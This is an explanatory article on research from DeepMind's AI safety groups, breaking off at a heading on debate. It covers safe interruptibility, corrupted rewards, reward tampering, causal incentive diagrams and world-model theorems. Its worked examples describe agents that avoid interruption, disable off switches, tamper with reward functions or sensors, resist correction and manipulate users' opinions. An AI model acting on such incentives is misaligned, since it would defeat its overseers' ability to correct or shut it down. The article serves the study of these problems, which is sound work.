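# Research lines and careers that came out of DeepMind's AI safety groups

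## DeepMind's safety groups and how influence can be traced

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Since about 2016 the laboratory has employed groups that work on technical AI safety. Much of their work starts from the problem that an AI system can do exactly what its designers told it to do and still not do what they meant. Some researchers collected cases of *specification gaming*, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Others analysed *reward tampering*, where a system raises its score by changing the process that produces the score, and drew causal diagrams to find out when a system has an incentive to do that. The groups also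 worked on *impact measures* (penalties for needless side effects) and *scalable oversight* (methods by which people can judge AI work that they could not judge unaided).

Former members of these groups now work across the field, and researchers who never worked at DeepMind use its terms and test environments. This does not establish that a large part of AI safety research descends from the laboratory. Several of the ideas are older than DeepMind, some came from other companies, and a number of the people had made up their minds about AI risk before DeepMind hired them.

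### Reinforcement learning and the stated objective

Most of the groups' early work concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. Jan Leike joined DeepMind in 2016, the year he finished his doctorate. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), he called reinforcement learning the field's best formal model of strong AI.

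An *agent* acts in an *environment*, one step at a time. At each step it finds itself in some *state*, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is just a number. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses; in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), his own doctoral thesis, Legg gave the example of always turning left at each intersection of a maze. Training pushes the policy towards the largest total reward, usually with a discount on reward that comes late:

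r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than the same reward now. The agent does not know the environment at the start, so it has to explore. Exploring means giving up some reward and, as Leike noted, can lead the agent into traps from which it cannot recover.

The *reward function* is the rule that assigns the rewards. Designers write it or train another model to produce it, and it is the agent's only information about what they want. Suppose an agent earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the shortest path. The agent will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the agent could still damage the electrical socket, the wall, or anything else nobody thought to list. Better training does not solve this, because the agent is already doing well by its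 reward function. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who gave this example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, stressed that a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

### Marcus Hutter and the theory of ideal agents

Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist who worked at the IDSIA institute near Lugano and then at the Australian National University, supervised the doctorates of Legg, Leike and Tom Everitt. Everitt later led much of DeepMind's work on agent incentives. On *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*, which he began in 2000, Hutter records that he hired Legg in 2003 to investigate a model called AIXI.

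AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learner. It builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, in which a predictor considers every computer program that could have generated the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. Hutter extended this from prediction to action. At each step AIXI gives the same kind of weight to every program that fits its history of actions, observations and rewards, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the weighted programs. No computer can run AIXI, because the theory assumes infinite computing power. Legg saw it mainly as a theoretical tool for studying the properties of a superintelligent machine.

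Legg and Hutter also derived a definition of intelligence from AIXI, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version adds up the agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. In his thesis, Leike partly undermined this definition by proving that an unlucky or adversarial choice of the initial weights makes AIXI misbehave drastically. The intelligence score therefore depends on a choice that has no objective standard.

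This theory appeals to safety researchers because it assumes so little about the agent's design. AIXI maximises the reward it receives, and nothing in its definition ties that reward to the task its designers intended. Researchers can therefore ask precisely what an extremely capable agent would do if it could control its own reward signal, years before anyone can build one. DeepMind's first formal safety papers addressed questions of this kind.

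In the last chapter of his 2008 thesis, Legg discussed whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He argued that if there was even a small probability of such machines in the foreseeable future, people should prepare for them, because it would be too late to think the issues through once their arrival seemed likely. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which aimed to build them.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

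In June 2016 Amodei and five colleagues published the paper that set the young field's agenda. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, sorted accidents by where the design process goes wrong, and illustrated each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | Where the fault lies | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out most of the environment | Knock over a vase because that is faster |
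| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throw out a stray cellphone along with the candy wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The agent learns by trying harmful things | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Training conditions differ from conditions of use | Bring office habits to a factory floor |

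Few of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were new in 2016, and the paper discusses earlier work at length. For side effects it cites an informal 2012 discussion of "low impact agents" by Stuart Armstrong, and for one route to reward hacking it cites Goodhart's law, the economists' observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The paper turned worries that had mostly come up in arguments about superintelligence into machine learning problems with proposed experiments. It argues that the extreme scenarios are unnecessary and can lead to imprecise speculation.

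"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses ways to penalise an agent for side effects. Penalising the distance between the present state and the initial state would make the agent resist all change, including the actions of other people. It would be better to compare the future under the agent's policy with the future in which the agent does nothing, but doing nothing is unsafe for a robot in the middle of carrying a heavy box. DeepMind researchers later built and tested penalties of this kind and had to deal with the same difficulties.

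"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, none of whom worked at DeepMind. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. So DeepMind did not originate every problem it worked on, and the term "scalable oversight" reached it from outside. This is easy to miss because Google Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023, and anyone who goes by today's company names would credit the laboratory with half of the authors. There was some contact at the time, however, as the acknowledgements thank Legg, Laurent Orseau and Victoria Krakovna for detailed feedback.

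### The groups from 2016 to 2026

It is not entirely clear when safety work at DeepMind began. In a 2023 profile, TIME credited Legg with leading the technical safety team since the company's founding. Business Insider reported in 2016 that DeepMind had hired Krakovna, Leike and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group, but could not find out when the group had formed. Before 2016 there may have been little more than Legg's own interest, but that year outsiders could see a group with staff.

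The three had different backgrounds. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston organisation that works to reduce existential risks. Leike was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Ortega had a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning and had applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to decision-making. Nothing in the report of his hiring suggests an earlier interest in AI risk.

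Before the merger, DeepMind had more than one team working on AI safety. An agent alignment team studied how to get agents to act as their users intend, and a scalable alignment team focused on how people could supervise capable systems. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, a page from that period, refers to "AI safety teams" and divides their work into specification, robustness and assurance. A separate unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, handled wider social questions.

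After the merger Legg, until then chief scientist, became chief AGI scientist (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can). By 2024 the day-to-day leadership had passed to others. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) named Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as the leaders and Legg as executive sponsor. Dragan and Shah had both come from Berkeley. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by that point in 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. Legg also leads an AGI Safety Council that deals with extreme risks from future systems, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page.

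The most recent account, Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describes the AGI Safety and Alignment Team as the main group at Google DeepMind "working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from ...". The work has moved a long way from the study of ideal agents. Members monitor the written reasoning of language models, build tests for sabotage, study what goes on inside the models, and work with the teams that train Gemini, Google's family of models. The team used to avoid Gemini's current problems because working on them took a lot of effort and they seemed poor analogies for future risks. Its leaders now think that today's models resemble the systems that will matter, and they want the team's results used in production.

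Two of the four older research lines still have their own headings in that summary, scalable oversight as "amplified oversight" and causal incentives as "causal alignment". Reward hacking appears within the work on oversight. Impact measures do not appear, which suggests looking elsewhere for work that grew out of them.

### Five signs of descent

Several kinds of record can link later research to these groups: supervision, joint papers, moves between employers, reuse of a method, and influences that researchers themselves acknowledge. Each can mislead in a different way.

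Supervision is the easiest link to establish, because a thesis names the supervisor on its title page. It is harder to establish what the student took from the supervisor. In the preface to his thesis, Legg separates his own contributions from Hutter's chapter by chapter, and he claims the closing discussion of the future of machine intelligence as his own. Hutter can therefore take much of the credit for Legg's mathematical thinking, but probably little for his concern about safety.

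Joint papers show that people worked on the same problem at the same time. ML Anthology's bibliography *Legg, Shane* lists Legg as a coauthor with Krakovna and Orseau on a 2020 paper about side effects, with Everitt and Ortega on a 2021 paper about agent incentives, and with Leike and Berkeley's Stuart Russell on another 2021 paper about comparing reward functions. Evidently, a small group worked on several of the research lines. But author lists don't show who influenced whom, and a senior researcher can be listed on a paper for many reasons.

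Moves between employers are easy to date but hard to interpret. Hutter moved to DeepMind in 2019, recruited by his former student. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, as DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) reported. His move shows that someone who knew the team's methods now works elsewhere, but finding out whether he uses them there requires looking at his later work.

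The reuse of a method is better evidence, provided that the method is specific enough. Two groups worried about side effects could each think of penalizing change without having heard of each other. They are less likely to arrive independently at the same code, test environment or unusual set of terms. Ortega and his colleague Vishal Maini proposed the division into specification, robustness and assurance in 2018. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), a paper on a different branch of AI research, adopts all three categories, credits Ortega and Maini, and illustrates specification with a robot vacuum that punctures its own bag so that it can keep collecting the same dirt. This is clear evidence that the vocabulary spread, but not that it changed anyone's experiments.

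Researchers often acknowledge earlier work, but many of these acknowledgments are weak evidence of influence because citing well-known papers is routine. They are most informative when they are unexpected. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), to which Google DeepMind's safety researchers contributed, opens its safety section with the 2016 taxonomy from Google Brain and OpenAI, so in this case DeepMind was the one influenced. Researchers' claims about their own influence deserve more caution. Shah and Farquhar write that their work "meaningfully moved the field" towards valuing the written reasoning of models as a safety tool. They offer this as an impression and may well be right, but accounts from the people whose minds changed would be better evidence.

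### Rival explanations

Even when several signs point to DeepMind's influence, the resemblance may have another cause. For the formal work, the obvious candidate is a shared earlier influence. If Leike and Everitt both analyse agents in the style of AIXI, they could have learned it from Hutter in Canberra rather than at DeepMind. Orseau's connections fit this explanation too. Legg thanked him in 2008 and Leike thanked him in 2016, and he has written papers with Hutter and with Legg, so DeepMind drew on an existing network.

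The main difficulty in tracing work on specification gaming to DeepMind is that people may have discovered the problem independently. People who design things by automated search have run into it for decades. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design a circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC. An engineer who reports something similar today has taken at most the name from DeepMind.

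Selection is another problem, and it matters most for careers. If a laboratory hires people who already care about AI risk, their later work on AI risk is weak evidence that the laboratory influenced them. Krakovna had founded an institute on the subject. Leike had run workshops with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that Legg had praised in his thesis under its earlier name. Legg told TIME that he used to talk to job applicants about AGI's possible timing and risks to see how they reacted, because he thought it important that they could think about such things.

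One way to trace DeepMind's influence is to compare what people did before they joined with what they did afterwards. When DeepMind hired Leike, he was already asking on his website how to design or learn a good objective function, so he did not get the question from DeepMind. But his thesis consists of proofs about agents that no one can build, and within about a year of joining he was running experiments on real learning algorithms in small simulated worlds. DeepMind is therefore more likely to have influenced his methods than his choice of question.

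## Formal theory of reward tampering and agent incentives

While Leike was turning to experiments, other researchers in and around DeepMind kept proving theorems. They studied whether a learning agent will resist being switched off, how it behaves when its reward signal is faulty, and when it would benefit from corrupting that signal. Later they asked whether a designer could answer these questions from a diagram of the system before building it.

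### Interruptible agents

An agent that loses reward whenever somebody interrupts it may learn to prevent interruptions, for instance by disabling the off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and in the rain the operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from its rewards will come to prefer sorting, although the operator only meant to keep it dry.

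They treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. During an interruption, the agent follows a policy its designers fixed beforehand, such as stepping back from a cliff. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy, however often the operator overrides it, still converges to the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

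Two standard learning algorithms fare differently under this definition. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step they move one entry a little way towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ in the next state s′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

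Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Q-learning's target uses the best next action even when the operator has just forced a worse one, so interruptions do not bias what it learns. Sarsa's target uses the forced action, so the interruption lowers the estimated value of every state that leads to it. Orseau and Armstrong also proposed Safe Sarsa, which draws the next action in the target, a′, from the agent's own policy during an interruption.

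The paper gives a two-state example, with a discount of 0.5, of what goes wrong when an agent plans around its operator. One course of action earns a reward of 1 at every step, worth 2 in total, but passes through a state where the operator may interrupt. Staying put earns 0.9 a step, worth 1.8 in total. If the interruption takes effect at least half the time, the first course is worth at most 1.75, so the agent always stays put and the operator never gets to interrupt it.

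The guarantee holds only if the environment is finite, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent keeps exploring. An agent that always obeyed the button might never explore enough, so the probability of its obeying rises to 1 only in the limit. This is awkward for a safety device, because the button is least reliable early in training. Orseau and Armstrong proved a weaker result, about averages over time, for an idealized agent in the tradition of Hutter's work that learns in any deterministic computable environment, though not for AIXI itself, which explores too little. They left open the case of policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly and are now used for much of the fine-tuning of language models.

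Newspapers described "Safely Interruptible Agents" as a big red button for dangerous AI. Its theorem concerns how learning affects an agent that people can interrupt, which is a harder problem than installing an off switch. The paper's approach makes the agent indifferent to interruption, so the agent also has no reason to keep the switch working.

The idea came from outside DeepMind. Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed compensating agents for interruptions in 2015, and Nate Soares and colleagues had used the proposal in a paper on corrigibility, the property of not resisting correction. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) therefore presented the result as a new approach to corrigibility.

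### Faulty rewards

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the reward function was correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) dropped that assumption. Everitt was still at the Australian National University with Hutter, and their co-authors Krakovna, Orseau and Legg were at DeepMind. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score.

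In their model every state s has a true reward and a corruption function C_s, and the agent sees only the result:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Any true reward function with values between 0 and 1 can be flipped, so that a state worth 0.9 becomes worth 0.1, and some corruption function makes the flipped world look exactly like the original. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step. So the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

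Without limits on which rewards can be corrupt, nothing ties the observed reward to the true one, so it is unsurprising that an agent can fail. Everitt and colleagues proved a more worrying theorem, which assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. The theorem covers both an agent that maximises observed reward and one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. For both, the average loss per step can reach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that may be corrupt. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The second agent fails because it can't check which states are corrupt. It settles on the observed reward that seems the best sign of high true reward, but the state showing that reward may be corrupt.

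The robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so it has no independent way to check whether that reward is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues proposed *decoupled* feedback, in which the agent can learn about one state while it is in another, for example from stories, careful human evaluation, or watching an expert. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state that it can assess from a known safe state or from more than 2q different states, since a majority vote must be right in the latter case. Assuming that q is small is reasonable for broken sensors, the case they had in mind, but much less so for an agent that can corrupt more sources itself.

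### Reward tampering and its remedies

By 2019 Everitt was at DeepMind and had narrowed the question to corruption that the agent causes itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguished two kinds. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the human feedback that trains the program. In *input tampering*, it leaves the program alone and feeds it false information, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. Neither kind covers an agent that merely finds a loophole in an unchanged reward function.

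Their running example is a gridworld with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area. The reward at each step is

w_d × (diamonds in goal area) + w_r × (rocks in goal area)

and the weights start out wrong, so the agent scores for rocks. If it passes the user's square, the user sets the weights right. Two other squares flip the weights between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. An optimal reinforcement learner sets both weights to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.

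*Current-reward-function optimisation* is one remedy. Everitt and colleagues credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k the agent imagines possible futures and scores all of them with the reward function it has now:

ordinary agent: R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …
current-function agent: R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

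S_t is the state at time t, and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time. An agent that evaluates future outcomes with today's reward function gains nothing directly by installing one that gives higher rewards tomorrow.

An agent that judges its plans by its present reward function can be *time-inconsistent*. When the user legitimately corrects the function, the agent's goals change, so it may spend some steps pushing rocks into the goal area and later steps pushing them out. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect its present reward function, even a wrong one, because a future self with different goals would undo its work. Another design has the agent plan as though its present function would never change, so it neither resists nor seeks correction.

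| Agent | What it maximises | Behaviour among the rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Whatever reward it will observe | Sets both weights to +1 and collects everything |
| Current function, foresees its own change of goals | Reward by today's function | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current function, ignores its own change of goals | Reward by today's function, as if it were permanent | Does not avoid the user, accepts correction, gathers diamonds |
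| Direct learner | What the user really wants, as far as it can infer this | Goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds |

The direct learner belongs to a different family of remedies, in which the agent treats the user's intentions as hidden and the user's feedback as evidence about them. It can plan for future corrections. It also has an incentive to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues note that it might forcibly interrogate the user. Its designers must correctly specify how feedback relates to intentions, and the agent cannot learn this from its own data.

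To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues discuss rewards that depend on the agent's whole history or on its beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond over its camera still believes there is no diamond there, so a belief-based reward would not reward the trick. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that.

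All the results for current-function agents depend on assumptions about what the reward function can affect. For example, the reward function must be private, meaning it influences the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues admit such assumptions are easy to miss. To find them, they drew a diagram of each design and looked for missing arrows.

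### Causal influence diagrams

Ronald Howard and other decision analysts had used influence diagrams since the 1980s to help people make decisions. DeepMind's researchers used them instead to predict what a trained system would do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) began with the variables that an agent has an incentive to observe or control. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt, Ryan Carey of Oxford, Eric Langlois of Toronto, Ortega and Legg, presents the mature version of the theory.

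A *causal influence diagram* is a directed graph with no loops. Its nodes are decisions (D), ordinary variables, and utilities (U), whose sum the agent tries to maximize. Arrows into ordinary variables and utilities represent causal influence, as defined in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. The diagram does not include numerical values. A full model also needs a function and a source of randomness for every node except the decision, whose function is the agent's policy.

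An observation is *nonrequisite* if it carries no further information about the utilities that the decision can affect once the agent knows its other observations and its own decision. A standard graphical test, d-separation, shows whether this is the case. Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision gives a trimmed graph, and four incentives then have simple tests.

| Incentive for a variable X | Meaning | Test on the graph |
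|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent would do better if it could observe X before deciding | Add an arrow X → D; X is not nonrequisite in the new graph |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy reacts to changes in X | A directed path from X to D in the trimmed graph |
| Value of control | The agent would do better if it could set X itself | A directed path from X to U in the trimmed graph |
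| Instrumental control incentive | Influencing X through its decision is a means to utility | A directed path from D through X to U in the full graph |

The value-of-information test applies only to variables that the decision cannot affect, because otherwise the added arrow would create a loop. Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. Soundness means that if a graph fails a test, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. Completeness means that if a graph passes, at least one choice of numbers produces it, so passing shows only that the incentive is possible.

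The response incentive is useful for questions of fairness. For example, a university might predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Suppose race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the grade, but gender does not. The predictor never sees race, but there is a path from race through high school to the prediction, so every optimal predictor may respond to race. Gender produces no such incentive, although the predictor sees it directly. If the university hides the high school, the response incentive disappears, but race gains value of information, which means the predictor would use race if the data leaked it.

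### A worked example

Take an invented recommender that shows a user two articles in turn and gets one point per click. A neutral first article earns a click with probability 0.5, and so does the article after it. A polarising first article earns a click with probability only 0.4, but it shifts the user's opinions so that the second article earns one with probability 0.9. Suppose the rule for choosing the second article is already fixed, so that the only decision is the first article. The diagram has two routes from decision to utility:

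first article → first click
first article → opinion → second click

Opinion lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. An optimal recommender shows the polarising article, which gets 1.3 expected clicks in total, against 1.0 for the neutral one. If it showed the polarising article but the user's opinion were what it would have been after the neutral one, the expected total would fall to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The recommender therefore gains 0.4 expected clicks through its effect on the user's opinion, which confirms that the incentive is present.

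Punishing polarisation would require somebody to write down which opinions users ought to hold. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed removing the incentive instead. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. The agent's training score then leaves out any effect that travels through the delicate part. In practice the designers choose a default action, work out how the delicate part would develop after that action, and score every other action as though the delicate part had developed that way. With the neutral article as the default, the scores come out like this:

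| First article | First click | Second click, real opinion | Ordinary score | Second click, opinion held at default | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarising | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The system now recommends the neutral article. The general result follows almost immediately from the graphical test, because the graph for the new objective has no path from the decision into the delicate part.

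The method does not stop an agent from shifting a user's opinions as a side effect. If the polarising article had earned its own click with probability 0.6, it would score 1.1 and the agent would choose it. The user's opinions would shift just the same, though the agent would no longer be trying to shift them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only where the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to damage it, and that stability seems hard to prove.

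Their own experiment supports this. They used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Preferences still drifted, though, even under a policy that recommended articles at random. The method also requires the designers to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Over more than one time step, they cannot in general estimate this from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

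Farquhar and colleagues also showed that several earlier proposals are special cases of their own. For instance, current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function fixed, just as the example holds opinion fixed.

### Finding the agent in a system

Using the diagrams requires knowing which node is the decision. This is obvious for a robot in a maze, but may not be for a large system with many trained parts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse crossing slippery ice to reach some cheese will, after time to adapt, choose a different direction if the cheese is moved or the ice is made slippery in a different way, whereas a ball rolling over the same ice will not adapt.

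The formal version of the test pairs each ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule that sets its value. An experimenter intervenes on the rules and observes which other rules change. If the rule for the mouse's choice depends on the rule for where the cheese is, the choice is a decision and getting the cheese is a utility. Under the paper's assumptions, an algorithm can recover a causal influence diagram from such interventions, so the designer does not have to draw it from intuition.

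A later paper on the same question, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), objects that the algorithm's result depends on whether the modeller has included mechanism variables, so it can find an agent in one description of a situation and none in an essentially identical one. It also objects that the algorithm assumes some variables represent utilities and gives only a yes-or-no answer. The paper instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, where a system is goal-directed to the extent that supposing it pursues some goal lets one predict its decisions better. Both papers take the underlying idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that to treat something as an agent is to explain its behaviour by its reasons.

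### What capable agents must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent making good decisions across a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

The proof works by treating the agent as a measuring instrument. Suppose an agent chooses A under one change to the environment and B under another. Now put it in a situation where the first change occurs with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, and raise q gradually. At some value the agent switches from B to A. An optimal agent switches exactly where the two choices are equally good:

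q × (advantage of A under the first change) = (1 − q) × (advantage of B under the second)

The switching point therefore reveals the ratio of the two advantages, which depends on how the environment's variables cause one another. The ratios from enough different changes give equations that determine the causal graph and its probabilities, or an approximation of them if the agent is only nearly optimal.

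The assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with a very large family of changes and have the information to adapt its policy to each one. Some changes must alter the best decision. The decision must also not affect the other variables that determine the utility. This holds for a doctor's diagnosis, which does not change the disease, but not for the recommender, whose articles change opinions.

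*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and colleagues, covers agents that change their surroundings. The environment is finite and fully visible, its rules are fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of a sequence of steps, and its chance of reaching any goal up to a certain length must be within a fixed factor of the best possible chance. Under these conditions, anyone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can recover the probabilities that govern the environment.

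The proof again looks for a switching point. Suppose pushing a lever opens a door with unknown probability. The agent must choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times in 100 pushes or having it open more than k times, and show its choice by its first action. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k is near 30, it behaves as though the probability were about 0.3. Longer goals give more precise estimates. The paper also proves that an agent competent only at one-step goals need not contain any such model.

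How much the theorem establishes depends on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes how broadly the term is now used, covering learned simulators, video generators and much else, and notes that even a policy can implicitly contain a model of the world. The theorem supports only this implicit sense. It shows that the probabilities can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but not whether the agent has a separate component that stores them or consults them when it plans.

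### Unknown diagrams and imperfect agents

Critics can object that the incentive tests require knowledge that designers lack. Everitt and colleagues concede in *Agent Incentives* that the causal relationships "must be known", but reply that many of them follow from the designers' own choices. An engineer does know what the recommender observes and what earns it a point, but the arrow from first article to opinion is a claim about people, which design choices don't settle. If designers leave that arrow out, the test finds no incentive to influence opinion, even though training still finds the policy that earns 1.3 clicks.

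*Discovering Agents* helps only where experimenters can intervene freely on the system and watch it adapt. The world-model theorems suggest recovering the causal structure from a capable agent's own decisions instead. But the agent must first be very capable, so an arrow missing from the diagram would be found only once the agent could exploit it. The objection therefore still limits what a diagram can establish. Drawing one does still require its author to state each assumption as a missing arrow that others can dispute.

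The tests also describe optimal policies, and trained systems are seldom optimal. A recommender may have an incentive to polarise and never discover it, which is why Everitt and colleagues say that incentives to tamper will matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. More troublingly, a system with no incentive to tamper under its training objective may do so anyway, because training left it with some other goal or habit. The work on reward tampering explicitly covers only *outer alignment*, whether the training objective rewards the right thing, and leaves out *inner alignment*, whether the trained system ends up pursuing that objective.

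The newer theorems allow for agents that fall short of optimal by a bounded amount, but the incentive results make no comparable allowance. The incentive results are therefore most useful at the design stage, when an engineer can still choose an objective that does not reward tampering. They are weak as predictions about a finished model, and from 2020 DeepMind's researchers began testing the question in simulations.

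### Theorems as evidence of descent

Some kinds of influence are unusually easy to see in theorems, because a later proof has to name the results it uses. The proof about path-specific objectives relies on the test for instrumental control incentives, which it cites by number. Carey and Everitt worked on both papers, however, so this shows continuity within a group. *Agent Incentives* lists several works that had already used the diagrams. Most have Hutter or someone from DeepMind as an author. The clearest exception is a 2020 paper by Koen Holtman, whom Everitt and colleagues thank for feedback. Causal Incentives, an informal group of researchers that formed around this work, keeps a list of its papers and maintains PyCID, a software package for analysing the diagrams.

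There is some evidence of influence further afield, though it is thinner. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a general survey of its field, explains five incentive concepts and refers readers to Everitt and colleagues for details, so the vocabulary had reached people with no particular interest in AI safety. Other researchers extended safe interruptibility to several agents that learn side by side. Judging by its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), on what robust decision-making requires of an agent, cites both world-model papers. The extensions are better evidence of influence than a routine citation, since extending a theorem means working through its assumptions. None of these papers shows whether any engineer changed a product because of the theory.

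Publishing a result first does not show that it depended on DeepMind. After the preprint of *Agent Incentives* appeared, two groups, both including the causality researcher Elias Bareinboim, independently proved that the test for value of information is complete, so that theorem would have existed within about a year anyway. The concept of an instrumental control incentive, which had no exact counterpart in the older literature, is more likely to have depended on this group.

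## Complexity theory of debate and the theorists who joined the work

DeepMind's formal work on scalable oversight came from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. This line of work began at OpenAI with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed that two AI systems should argue in front of a human judge. Christiano and Amodei had both worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Geoffrey Irving later moved to DeepMind and brought the debate research with him.

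In the game they proposed, two agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements before a judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent is trained to win. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument on which the agents disagree most, not a full comparison of the two places.

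The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regarded this as an empirical question for people and real AI systems, and a later section covers the experiments. Theorists study how much a judge could learn from a debate if the claim were true.

### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

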